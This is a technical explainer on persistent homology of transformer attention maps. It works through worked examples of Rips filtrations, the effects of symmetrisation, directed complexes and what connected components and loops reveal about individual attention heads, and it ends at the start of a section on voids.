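# Persistent homology of transformer attention maps: how it is done and what it shows about a model

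## What attention maps and persistent homology are

Persistent homology is a method from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies shape without regard to exact sizes and angles. It starts from a set of points and the distances between them, raises a distance threshold from zero, and records when each connected group, loop and hollow space forms and disappears. Since 2021 researchers have applied it to attention maps, the tables of weights a language model uses to mix information between the words of a text. They have used it to detect machine-written text, ungrammatical sentences, hallucinated answers and manipulated prompts, and to describe what separate parts of a model do.

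### Attention maps

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT, a Google model used in much of the research on attention topology, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. It puts a special classification token in front of every input and uses a separator token to mark off sentences (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*), so its attention maps include these tokens as well as those from the text. The model represents each token by a vector (768 numbers in the smaller of the two original versions) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector using the others. A layer's output vectors are called hidden states.

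The mixing happens in attention heads. Each layer contains several of them, working in parallel, and each head computes its own table of weights. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the formula:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The head multiplies each token's vector by two learned matrices to get a query and a key, each of length d (64 in the original model). The queries are the rows of Q and the keys are the rows of K. The entry of QKᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, a raw score for how much token i should draw on token j. Dividing by √d keeps these scores from growing with d. If the components of the two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave the softmax with extremely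 small gradients, which hampers training.

Softmax is applied to each row separately. It replaces every score s with eˢ and divides by the row's total, so all weights are positive and every row sums to 1. For example, if a token's scores in a three-token text are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their total is 11.11, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then uses the row's weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and outputs that average for the token. The table A of these weights is the attention map. Its columns need not sum to 1, so one token can receive a large weight from every row. Because queries and keys come from different matrices, the weight of token i on token j usually differs from the weight of j on i.

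So far, every token can draw on every other. A model that generates text can't work that way, because the later tokens don't exist yet. In training they do exist, but the model could then copy the answer. Vaswani and colleagues therefore use a causal mask, which sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. The weights for those positions become exactly 0, and the other weights in the row grow so that the row still sums to 1. If the token in the example is second of three, its weights become 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The mask makes every entry above the diagonal of the map 0, so the first row of a three-token map is 1, 0, 0 for any text.

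The original transformer had two halves, an encoder that read the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Many later models keep only one half. BERT is an encoder. Its attention runs in both directions, and Devlin and colleagues trained it to fill in hidden tokens, 15 percent of each text, from the context on both sides. GPT, Llama and Mistral are decoders and apply the causal mask throughout. This difference affects the topology because an encoder's map has two positive weights for every pair of tokens, one in each direction, while a decoder's map always has a zero for one of them.

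### Why one cut-off is not enough

The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for one sentence. The larger has 24 layers of 16 heads and produces 384. In *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, AlMarri (2026) turns each of the smaller model's 144 maps into a graph. For a text of 128 tokens, each map holds 16,384 weights, which makes about 2.4 million for the smaller model and 6.3 million for the larger, too many to read by eye. Picking out the biggest weights doesn't help much, because they often don't connect one word to another. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Kevin Clark and colleagues extracted BERT's maps for 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that heads often put more than half of their attention on the special tokens, periods and commas.

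An attention map can be summarized as a graph, with one dot per token and a link wherever the weight between two tokens exceeds some cut-off. One can then count the graph's separate pieces and loops, but the counts depend on the cut-off. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* with the sentence "I love you", which BERT processes as five tokens. In one head, leaving out links with a weight below 0.2 gives a single connected piece with six links and two loops. A higher cut-off splits it into two pieces and removes both loops, and an even higher one leaves five isolated tokens.

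Whether this head's graph is one piece with two loops or two pieces with none depends on the cut-off, and nothing about the model singles out 0.2 or any other value. *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (Snopov and Golubinsky, 2024) describes the same problem in attention maps of program code, where moving the cut-off can change the graph significantly. Persistent homology avoids choosing a single cut-off by going through all of them and recording where each piece or loop appears and disappears.

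### Simplices, the Rips complex and the filtration

Persistent homology uses simplices as building blocks: a point, an edge between two points, a filled triangle on three, a solid tetrahedron on four, and so on in higher dimensions. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that contains all the faces of each of its members, so a complex that contains a filled triangle also contains the triangle's edges and corners.

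The Rips complex at a threshold r is built by joining every pair of points at most r apart with an edge, then filling in every triangle, tetrahedron and higher-dimensional simplex whose edges are all present. Raising r can add simplices but never removes any, so the complexes for increasing r form a nested sequence, called a filtration.

Virk (2019), in *Rips Complexes as Nerves and a Functorial Dowker-Nerve Diagram*, works through a small case, the six corners of a regular hexagon with side 1. Neighbouring corners are 1 apart, corners two steps apart are √3 (about 1.73) apart, and opposite corners are 2 apart. No other distances occur, so the complex changes at only three thresholds:

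- Below 1 there are six separate points.
- From 1 to 1.73 the six sides of the hexagon are present. They form a ring, and the ring stays open because no three corners all lie within the threshold of one another.
- From 1.73 to 2 each corner has an edge to every other corner except the opposite one. That makes 12 edges and 8 filled triangles, and they fit together like the faces of an octahedron. The octahedron is hollow: any four corners include an opposite pair, so no tetrahedron can form.
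- From 2 upwards every pair is joined, everything fills in, and no hole of any kind remains.

### Birth, death and the persistence diagram

Homology gives the words "group", "loop" and "void" an exact meaning. With arithmetic modulo 2, a common choice in computation, a p-chain is any set of p-dimensional simplices, and its boundary consists of the faces one dimension lower that occur an odd number of times. A chain with an empty boundary is a cycle. Some cycles are themselves the boundary of a chain one dimension up, which means that something fills them. The homology group

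$$H_p = \frac{\{p\text{-cycles}\}}{\{\text{boundaries of } (p+1)\text{-chains}\}}$$

keeps the cycles that nothing fills, and it treats two cycles as the same when together they bound something. Its rank is the Betti number βₚ. For p = 0 this number counts connected components, for p = 1 loops and for p = 2 enclosed voids.

In the hexagon, the six sides form a cycle, since each corner lies on exactly two of them. Until 1.73 there are no triangles to fill it, so H1 contains one loop. At 1.73 the triangle on corners 1, 3 and 5 appears, along with the three thin triangles that flank it. Together, these four triangles have the hexagon as their boundary, so they fill the loop. The triangle on corners 2, 4 and 6 and its own three thin triangles also appear, filling the same hexagon a second time. The two fillings meet along the hexagon and enclose a void, like two bowls set rim to rim, which is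 recorded in H2.

A feature's birth is the threshold at which it appears, its death is the threshold at which it disappears, and its persistence is death minus birth. Every point starts as a separate component at threshold 0. Each time an edge joins two components, one of them dies, and it doesn't matter which because they have the same birth. A set of n points therefore has n − 1 finite deaths in H0 and one component that never dies. The finite deaths are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that links all the points. AlMarri computes H0 from this tree, without building any triangles.

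A persistence diagram plots each feature as a point, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical. For the hexagon it looks like this, with C for components, L for the loop, V for the void and dots for the diagonal where birth equals death:

```
death
  ∞   C
 2.00 |             V .
 1.75 |       L     .
 1.50 |           .
 1.25 |         .
 1.00 C       .
 0.75 |     .
 0.50 |   .
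 0.25 | .
 0.00 +-------+-------+
      0       1       2   birth
```

The C at (0, 1) stands for five overlapping points, one for each component that dies when the sides appear. The C at infinity is the component that survives; researchers often leave it out, because every data set has one. The loop is at (1, 1.73) and the void at (1.73, 2). Every point lies above the diagonal, and the higher above it, the longer the feature lasted. The loop lasted 0.73 and the void 0.27. The Betti numbers at a threshold t are the numbers of points of each type with birth at or before t and death after it. At t = 1.5 there is one component, one loop and no void. A barcode holds the same information, with a horizontal bar from birth to death in place of each point.

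Readers usually take features far from the diagonal as real structure and features close to it as noise. Snopov and Golubinsky, for instance, treat long-lived features as stable and short-lived ones as highly susceptible to noise. The hexagon shows that this rule can mislead. Its diagram contains a void, although six points in the plane enclose no void in any ordinary sense. The void appears because the Rips complex fills triangles by pairwise distance alone. The Čech complex, which fills a triangle only when balls around its corners share a common point, can't produce a void from points in the plane, but it is harder to compute. *Vietoris-Rips Complexes of Regular Polygons* (2018) proves that finite samples from a regular polygon, however dense, can yield an essentially arbitrary number of such voids. Reading a point in H2 as real structure therefore needs more justification than reading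 a point in H0 that way.

H2 also takes a lot of computation. Finding when voids die requires tetrahedra, and a map of 128 tokens can have about 10.7 million of them, compared with 341,376 triangles. Much of the work on attention maps stops at H1 or even H0.

"Loop" has two meanings in this literature. In a plain graph, where triangles are not filled in, the number of independent loops is edges minus points plus components. For "I love you" at the lowest threshold, that is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2. These loops never disappear as edges are added, because nothing can fill them. In a Rips complex, three tokens that all link to one another form a filled triangle, which is not a loop, so a loop needs at least four points. Kushnareva and colleagues use the first meaning when they count loops in the plain graph at a fixed set of thresholds, and the second when they compute barcodes with software that fills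 the triangles.

### Attention maps and hidden states

The Rips construction needs only a table with one number for each pair of points. It does not require coordinates, and, as AlMarri notes, the numbers need not satisfy the triangle inequality. An attention map is nearly such a table, but it has two numbers per pair, one in each direction, and a strong connection has a large number where a distance would be small. Kushnareva and colleagues, who to their knowledge were the first to apply topological data analysis to attention maps, removed the directions and replaced each weight w with 1 − w. They did this for every head of BERT, on texts cut to 128 tokens, to tell human writing from machine writing.

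Other researchers apply persistent homology to a model's hidden states. The titles and the vocabulary are so similar that one can easily take a result about hidden states for a result about attention. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, follow many prompts as they move through a model's layers. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, compare large batches of normal and manipulated prompts. *TIPS* (2026) stays within one prompt but measures distances between the tokens' vectors. There is even a study, *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), that starts from attention maps and still asks a different question, because it flattens each head's whole map into a single point. It helps to check what a point is and what the threshold measures:

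| Work | One point is | The filtration runs over |
|---|---|---|
| Kushnareva and colleagues | a token of one text, in one head | attention weight, from strong to weak |
| *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* | an attention head | distance between flattened attention maps |
| *TIPS* | a token of one prompt, at one layer | distance between hidden states |
| Fay and colleagues | a whole prompt, through its last token's hidden state | distance between hidden states |
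| Gardinazzi and colleagues | a whole prompt, through its last token's hidden state | the layers of the model |

Gardinazzi and colleagues use "persistence" in a different sense. They link each prompt to its nearest neighbours at every layer and apply zigzag persistence, a variant in which simplices can disappear as well as appear, so a long-lived feature is one that survives across many layers. In the main analysis by Fay and colleagues, each prompt is a single point, and each diagram is computed from 4,096 prompts. An attention map, by contrast, gives a diagram for one text in one head. A loop among thousands of prompts is not evidence of loops among the tokens of any one of them.

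Two tokens in the same text can also have almost identical hidden states yet give each other almost no attention weight. This is because the weight depends on a query and a key, which the head derives from the hidden states through two different matrices.

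## Turning an attention map into distances between tokens

To turn an attention map into one distance per pair of tokens, researchers have to decide which heads to use, which tokens to keep, how to combine the two weights of each pair, and how to convert a weight into a distance. They have made these choices differently, and some of the choices change which loops exist.

Take a head with four tokens in a ring. Each token gives 0.6 of its attention to the next token, 0.2 to the previous one, 0.1 to the one opposite and 0.1 to itself:

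$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

AlMarri averages the two attention weights between each pair of tokens and subtracts the average from 1. Neighbours in the ring have weights of 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.4, so their distance is 0.6. Opposite tokens have a weight of 0.1 in both directions, so their distance is 0.9. At threshold 0.6, the four sides of the ring appear and form a loop. At 0.9, the two diagonals appear, the Rips complex fills every triangle, and the loop dies. The persistence diagram has three finite H0 deaths at 0.6 and one loop at (0.6, 0.9).

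### One head or an average of heads

Most researchers compute a separate diagram for each head. *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues, 2022) shows how much heads can differ on the ungrammatical sentence "There is snowing today." The strongest links form a chain in a BERT head that attends to the next token and a star in one that attends to the separator token, and averaging the two maps would give neither shape.

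Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, average all the heads of a layer. This leaves one map per layer, which saves computation and suits their method, which links the graphs of successive layers, but averaging can destroy loops. Suppose a second head uses the same weights as the example, but its ring runs 1→3→2→4→1. On its own, it also has a loop from 0.6 to 0.9. In the average of the two heads, the pairs 2–3 and 1–4 are neighbours in both rings and keep a distance of 0.6, while the other four pairs have a distance of 0.75. Those four edges therefore appear together and all the triangles fill at once, so the averaged map has no loop.

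There is also some evidence that only a few heads carry the useful signal. In *The Topological BERT*, Perez and Reinauer (2022) trained a text classifier on diagrams from BERT's 144 heads and could cut the number of heads to ten without losing accuracy. Averaging all the heads would have mixed those ten with the other 134.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* compares whole heads by turning each head's map into a single point. According to an appendix, the maps come from a model's last 15 layers, and the distance between points is Euclidean. The ring head, with its 16 weights, becomes a point in 16 dimensions, and the same head with every arrow reversed becomes another point 1.13 away. This construction therefore keeps the directions and doesn't have to combine the two weights between a pair of tokens. But its loops are made of heads, and the appendix describes them as circular attention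 patterns. That doesn't follow, because heads can form a ring when each resembles the next, even if no head has a loop among its tokens. The appendix also lists the topological analysis as "not load-bearing" for the paper's core claims.

### Which tokens to keep

Padding tokens bring the texts in a batch to the same length. AlMarri removes their rows and columns because each padding token would otherwise add a point, and therefore a death in H0, unrelated to the text.

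Whether to keep special tokens is harder to decide. They aren't words, but much of the attention in BERT's heads often goes to them, and AlMarri keeps them. Without the separator, the star that Cherniavskii and colleagues found would lose its centre. The heads that mattered most to Perez and Reinauer's classifier were also mostly ones that attend to the separator. Someone studying only the relations between words might still drop these tokens, but would risk discarding most of what a head does.

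Dropping a token also lowers the sums of the rows that attended to it. Suppose token 4 in the ring is the separator. Removing it leaves three tokens, too few for a loop. Token 3 had given 0.6 of its attention to token 4, so its row now sums to only 0.4. If the rows are left unchanged, the distances remain 0.6 for the pair 1–2, 0.6 for 2–3 and 0.9 for 1–3. AlMarri divides each row by its sum after removing the padding. Doing the same here would multiply token 3's remaining weights by 2.5, and the distances would become 0.51, 0.42 and 0.81. Renormalising therefore most enlarges the small remaining weights of tokens that attended mostly to the separator.

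### Combining the two weights

Symmetrisation replaces the two weights of a pair by one number. Cherniavskii and colleagues take the larger weight and AlMarri takes the mean. Perez and Reinauer tried both, along with the smaller weight and the product of the two. In the ring these rules give:

| Rule | Weight between neighbours | Weight between opposites | Loop forms | Loop dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
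| Maximum | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The maximum of the two attention weights puts two tokens close together if either attends strongly to the other, while the minimum does so only if both do. The maximum suits heads in which attention mostly runs one way, for example from a verb to its object, because a weak return weight doesn't increase the distance. However, it gives the same distance whether the return weight is 0 or equal to the forward weight. The mean takes the return weight into account, but it gives the same distance for a one-sided pair (0.8 and 0) as for a mutual one (0.4 and 0.4).

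The rule can also change the order in which edges appear. A pair of tokens with weights 0.8 and 0 comes before a pair with 0.45 and 0.45 under the maximum, but after it under the mean. Different orders can produce different loops, so the two rules can give qualitatively different results.

In a decoder, the causal mask makes one of the two weights 0 for every pair of tokens. The minimum and the product are then useless because they put all tokens at distance 1 from each other. The maximum keeps the remaining weight. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 minus that weight as the length of an undirected edge. The mean halves the weight, so a distance d under the maximum becomes (1 + d)/2, and every distance lies between 0.5 and 1. The edges still enter the filtration in the same order and form the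 same loops, each with half the persistence. For decoders, the choice between maximum and mean is therefore a matter of scale, but it affects fixed thresholds. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, the graph would have no edges under the mean.

The mask itself has a larger effect. If the ring head had the same scores under a causal mask, token 1 could attend only to itself. Token 2 would give 0.67 to token 1, token 3 would give 0.25 to token 1 and 0.5 to token 2, and token 4 would keep its weights. The side between tokens 3 and 4 would have a weight of 0.2, less than the 0.25 on the diagonal between tokens 1 and 3. The diagonal would therefore be added before the side that closes the ring, and the loop would never form.

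### From weights to distances

After symmetrisation, the usual distance is 1 minus the weight. *What are you sinking?* (2025) uses this distance to study attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of the text. The formula keeps distances between 0 and 1, and a distance threshold of t corresponds to a weight of 1 − t. Any other decreasing function of the weight, such as the negative logarithm, would add the edges in the same order and produce the same components and loops at different thresholds. AlMarri sets the distance from each token to itself to 0, so a token's attention weight on itself (0.1 in the ring) does not directly affect the result.

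These numbers are not always true distances, because they can violate the triangle inequality, which requires that the direct distance between two points be no longer than a route through a third. The ring violates it under the maximum. Token 1 is 0.4 from token 2, and token 2 is 0.4 from token 3, but tokens 1 and 3 are 0.9 apart, which is more than the 0.8 through token 2. Bazarova and colleagues therefore use the term "pseudo-distances" and describe the space as non-metric.

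Persistent homology works all the same, because the Rips complex only compares each pair's distance with the threshold and never adds two distances together. A triangle appears when the longest of its three edges does, so it can't appear before any of them. The complexes are therefore valid and nested for any symmetric table of numbers. What goes missing is the geometric picture. Two tokens can both be close to a third and still be far from each other, so one shouldn't imagine the tokens as dots on a page. (For a decoder with the mean, the inequality always holds, because any two distances add up to at least 1 and no single distance exceeds 1.)

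An optional further step is min-max rescaling, which subtracts the smallest distance in the map and divides by the range:

$$d' = \frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

Rescaling spreads the distances over the whole interval from 0 to 1. In a long text, each row of the attention map divides its total of 1 among many tokens, so most distances fall just below 1. Rescaling makes such maps easier to compare by eye, but it discards the absolute strength of the attention. After rescaling, the ring's loop would run from 0 to 1, and so would the loop of a head whose attention is close to uniform, with 0.26 going to each neighbour and 0.24 each to the opposite token and the token itself.

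Rescaling also makes every feature depend on the most extreme weights. Suppose two tokens are added to the ring that attend only to themselves and each other, and the ring's tokens give them practically no attention, so the largest distance is 1. If the two new tokens give each other a weight of 0.4, the smallest distance is 0.6 and the ring's loop runs from 0 to 0.75 after rescaling. If they give each other 0.99, the smallest distance is 0.01 and the same loop runs from 0.60 to 0.90. The loop's persistence drops from 0.75 to 0.30, although no weight in the ring has changed. Heads with a very strong link between two special tokens would be especially prone to this.

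### Graph loops and Rips loops

Whether to fill the triangles is a separate decision from how to measure distance. In a bare graph, the loop count is edges minus tokens plus components, and no loop ever dies. For the ring, with the mean:

| Threshold | Edges | Components | Loops in the graph | Loops in the Rips complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
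| 0.9 and above | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Once every pair of tokens is joined, the same head has three loops as a graph and none as a Rips complex. The graph's final count depends only on the number of tokens, not on the head, because n tokens with every pair joined always have (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 loops, which is 8,001 for 128 tokens.

The births carry less information about shape than one might expect. Each new edge in a graph either merges two components or closes a loop, so the H0 deaths and H1 births together list the distance of every pair exactly once. For the ring, the deaths are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the births are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, which makes six numbers for six pairs. A classifier trained on such a diagram receives the full distribution of the attention weights, divided into edges that merge components and edges that close loops, and it could do well on that distribution alone. In a Rips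 complex, by contrast, most edges close a triangle as they are added and leave no loop of positive persistence, so a loop that does persist reflects how the weights are arranged among the tokens.

Perez and Reinauer computed both versions. For the bare graph, their software required a finite death value for every loop, so they set that value to 1. Cherniavskii and colleagues also use both, counting loops in the graph at fixed thresholds and computing barcodes from a Rips complex. Samaga and colleagues use bare graphs and keep only a fixed top share of each layer's weights as edges. Two texts of equal length then have nearly the same number of edges, apart from tokens' weights on themselves. By the formula above, their loop counts within a layer can differ only about as much as their component counts. Any further information in the loops must come from how they continue from layer to layer.

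### What symmetrisation erases

Reversing every arrow in the ring, so that each token gives 0.6 to the previous token and 0.2 to the next, swaps the two weights of each pair. Neither the mean nor the maximum changes. AlMarri proves a stronger result for the mean. Let P be an attention map and K a table of changes to it, such that

$$K^{\top} = -K, \qquad K\mathbf{1} = 0,$$

and P + K has no negative entries. The first condition means that whatever K adds to the weight of token i on token j, it subtracts from the weight of j on i. The second means that each row of K sums to 0. Then P and P + K are both valid attention maps with identical distances. The proof takes two steps. Rows of P + K still sum to 1, because K adds nothing to them. And the sum of the two weights of each pair is unchanged, because

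$$(P+K) + (P+K)^{\top} = P + P^{\top} + (K + K^{\top}) = P + P^{\top}.$$

AlMarri's example has three tokens. P is uniform attention, with every weight 1/3, and K pushes attention around a circle:

$$K = \varepsilon \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

With ε = 0.2, each token gives 0.53 of its attention to the next token and 0.13 to the previous one. All distances and both H0 deaths are still 2/3, as with uniform attention. AlMarri also computes a statistic without topology, the average difference between the two weights of a pair, which rises from 0 to 4ε/3, or 0.27.

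The four-token ring also has the same distances under the mean as a balanced ring with 0.4 in each direction, even though the original has 0.6 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. The loop from 0.6 to 0.9 is therefore not evidence that attention flows mainly in one direction around the ring. The maximum distinguishes the two rings, because the loop forms at 0.6 in the balanced ring and at 0.4 in the original.

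If two attention maps have the same distances and the same diagonal, their difference K must satisfy both of AlMarri's conditions, so the mean loses only circulation. K's columns also sum to 0, so each token receives the same total attention in both maps. Under a causal mask, the maps cannot differ even by a circulation, because every entry above the diagonal must stay 0, which makes K 0 both above and below it. AlMarri's result is therefore a problem for encoders such as BERT, the model in that study, but not for the maps of GPT or Llama.

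There is little evidence on whether the lost asymmetry matters. *Attention Geometry* (2026) splits a trained head into a symmetric part, which it treats as a metric, and a directed flow. Its language-model experiments suggest that induction, continuing a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, relies partly on directed circulation. Those models generate text, so their attention maps are masked, and the circulation is presumably in how a head scores pairs of tokens rather than in the map. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) tested a measure of asymmetry as a detector of hallucinated answers in 15 combinations of model and data set. Most results fell between 0.53 and 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but two reached 0.78 and 0.82. In AlMarri's comparison, simple attention statistics that included asymmetry classified sentences better than H0 did, but the comparison doesn't show that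 asymmetry was the reason.

### Homology that keeps the directions

In several constructions without symmetrisation, each arrow appears at a threshold of 1 minus its weight. In the ring, arrows to the next token appear at 0.4, those to the previous token at 0.8 and those to the opposite token at 0.9.

The directed flag complex fills a triangle only if its arrows put the three tokens in a consistent order. *Path homologies of deep feedforward networks* (2019) defines the complex's simplices as sequences of points in which every earlier point has an arrow to every later one. Arrows a→b, b→c and a→c therefore make a filled triangle, but if the third arrow is c→a instead, the triangle stays empty and the three tokens form a loop, which is impossible in a Rips complex. In AlMarri's example, such a loop forms at 2/3 − ε and dies at 2/3 + ε, when the reverse arrows complete the triangle. Its persistence,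 2ε, measures the circulation that taking the mean removes. Two tokens with arrows in both directions also count as a loop, because the arrows are separate edges. *Persistent Path Homology of Directed Networks* (2017) reports a proof that this kind of persistence is robust to noise in the weights.

A Dowker complex joins two points if a third has arrows to both, whereas a Rips complex joins two points that have a direct link (*Dynamic Neural Dowker Network*, 2024). For attention, a set of tokens forms a simplex if some single token attends to all of them strongly enough. Grouping the tokens that all attend to the same token instead gives the same homology, a result known as Dowker duality. Huber (2025), in *Flagifying the Dowker Complex*, proposes a variant that needs less computation. It keeps the Dowker edges and fills every triangle and higher simplex whose edges are present. For this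 variant, the duality is weaker above dimension 1. In a classification task on tumour tissue, the variant ran faster than the original and classified as well.

Path homology works on directed paths without building a complex first. It treats two routes with the same start and end as interchangeable. If the only arrows are a→b→c and a→d→c, the two routes fill the square, so it doesn't count as a loop. A one-way ring a→b→c→d→a isn't filled, so it does count. The directed flag complex has one loop in both cases. *First Betti number of the path homology of random directed graphs* (2021) notes that path homology can distinguish graphs that the directed flag complex can't, but requires more computation.

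Applied to the original ring and the balanced one, with each token at distance 0 from itself, the constructions give these loops:

| Construction | Ring with 0.6 forward and 0.2 back | Ring with 0.4 each way |
|---|---|---|
| Rips, mean | one, 0.6 to 0.9 | one, 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Rips, maximum | one, 0.4 to 0.9 | one, 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Directed flag complex | one, 0.4 to 0.9; four more, 0.8 to 0.9 | five, 0.6 to 0.9 |
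| Dowker complex | one, 0.4 to 0.8 | none |

Reversing every arrow in the ring changes none of these diagrams, because the reversed ring is the same ring with its tokens numbered in the opposite order, and the diagrams don't record which token is which.

For decoders, the directed flag complex is identical to the Rips complex under the maximum at thresholds below 1. Every arrow points to an earlier token, so any group of tokens in which every pair is linked already has a consistent order, and the directed flag complex fills it in. For the same reason, attention in a decoder never runs around a cycle of different tokens. The loops in decoder maps that Samaga and colleagues describe as "cyclic attention on tokens" are cycles only after they have removed the directions.

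*Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025) checks symmetrisation with a method that needs less computation than homology. It analyses attention through the Laplacian, a matrix built from a graph's weights whose eigenvalues describe how well connected the graph is. It then repeats the symmetrised analysis with directed versions. One version multiplies the two weights between a pair of tokens by complex numbers with opposite angles and averages the results, so a difference between the weights remains as an imaginary part.

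### Varying the construction on real text

Perez and Reinauer ran the most direct comparison of these choices. They trained BERT on four classification tasks for 4, 10 or 20 passes through the data (epochs). They then turned every head's diagram into a small image by blurring its points onto a grid, and gave the images to a convolutional network, a model designed for images. The table shows their results on CoLA, a set of sentences that linguists have judged acceptable or not, and on IMDB film reviews. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

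| Construction | CoLA, 4 epochs | CoLA, 10 epochs | CoLA, 20 epochs | IMDB, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, maximum | 0.539 | 0.585 | 0.591 | 0.818 |
| Graph, minimum | 0.548 | 0.579 | 0.579 | 0.828 |
| Graph, mean | 0.546 | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.813 |
| Graph, product | 0.524 | 0.552 | 0.576 | 0.310 |
| Filled triangles, maximum | 0.552 | 0.591 | 0.593 | 0.818 |
| Directed | 0.532 | 0.577 | 0.583 | not run |
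| BERT itself | 0.518 | 0.561 | 0.591 | 0.831 |

They conclude that the choice of symmetrisation is not crucial, which is mostly fair for the maximum, minimum and mean. Their classifier also relied on almost the same heads under different rules. When they picked the ten best heads using the maximum and then trained on diagrams made with the mean, the CoLA score was 0.555, compared with 0.546 for all 144 heads.

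The product is a clear exception. On the film reviews it scored 0.310 at best with this network, and only 0.721 after the network was tuned for that task. This may be because the reviews are long, averaging 88 tokens against 11 for CoLA sentences. With 88 tokens, a typical weight is around 0.01 and a typical product around 0.0001. Nearly all distances are then practically 1, and an image with a limited number of pixels can't distinguish them.

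Filling the triangles with the maximum raised the CoLA score by 0.013 at most. The directed version scored 0.010 to 0.020 lower than the undirected version with filled triangles in every comparison. This is the fair comparison because both versions fill the triangles. Perez and Reinauer suspect the software, because a different library produced the directed images, with different ranges, which may have made them harder for the network to compare. They ran the directed version only on CoLA because it was slow. Compared with BERT's own prediction, computing the images and classifying a sentence took about twice as long with the graph alone, 20 times as long with filled triangles and 70 times as long with directions. This is a weak test of whether direction matters, because it used one model and one set of short sentences, and the input may have been flawed.

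## What connected groups, loops and voids say about a head

In the diagram of a single head, H0 describes how strongly the tokens are connected, H1 describes rings of tokens with only weak links across the middle, and H2 describes closed shells of tokens. Each supports fewer conclusions than its name suggests. A single token that receives most of the attention can leave H1 and H2 empty, and such tokens are common in current models.

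### Connected groups

The finite H0 deaths are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, so H0 measures how strong the links along that tree are. Cherniavskii and colleagues summarise H0 by the average of these n − 1 lengths, which equals 1 minus the mean attention weight on the tree's edges.

The lengths don't show the tree's shape. In the two BERT heads that Cherniavskii and colleagues contrast, the star around the separator appears at a weight cut-off of 0.5 and the next-token chain at 0.1, which suggests that the star's links are stronger. H0 can still distinguish these two heads by the strength of their links.

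If the links are equally strong, the difference disappears. Take five tokens and two heads:

- In the chain head, each token gives 0.8 of its attention to the next token and 0.05 to each of the other four, itself included. The last token has no next token and gives 0.2 to every token.
- In the star head, every token gives 0.8 to the last token and 0.05 to each of the others.

Symmetrising with the maximum gives both heads four H0 deaths at 0.2 and no loops or voids, so their diagrams are identical. Distinguishing a chain from a star requires keeping the tree itself and counting the links at each token. The centre of this star has four links, while no token in the chain has more than two.

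The deaths also don't show how large the groups are. If six tokens have four deaths at 0.2 and one at 0.9, they form two groups with a weak link between them. Each group could have three tokens, or five tokens could form one group and an outlier the other.

In the chain and the star, each death is also 1 minus the largest weight in some token's row, so H0 adds nothing to a list of row maxima. H0 does add information when tokens split into groups. Suppose four tokens form two pairs, and each token gives a weight of 0.8 to its partner and 0.1 to each member of the other pair. All the row maxima are 0.8, but the deaths are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, and the late death at 0.9 shows the split.

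### Loops

The smallest loop has four tokens. Call them a, b, c and d in the order of the ring. The loop forms when the longest of the four sides appears. It dies when the shorter of the two diagonals appears, because that diagonal cuts the ring into two triangles and the Rips complex fills both at once. Its persistence is therefore

$$\min(d_{ac},\, d_{bd}) - \max(d_{ab},\, d_{bc},\, d_{cd},\, d_{da}),$$

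and the loop exists only if this number is positive. All four neighbouring pairs must have stronger links than either opposite pair, as in the ring from the previous section, whose loop ran from 0.6 to 0.9. A larger ring lasts until links across it have cut it into triangles, or until a token outside the ring links to every token on it.

In an attention map, a loop means that two tokens have two separate routes between them and no strong shortcut. Attention to the next token doesn't produce a loop by itself, because it links the tokens in a chain that never closes. The next-token head in Cherniavskii and colleagues' paper does have one loop, but only at a cut-off of 0.05. That loop depends on at least one link with a weight below 0.1, so it is weak evidence of what the head mainly does.

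The row sums limit how early a loop can form. Each row sums to 1, so the rows of the k tokens in a ring have a total weight of k. Averaging the two directions of each pair halves this total, so the ring's k sides have a combined weight of at most k/2. The weakest side therefore weighs at most 0.5, and no loop can form below a threshold of 0.5.

### Voids

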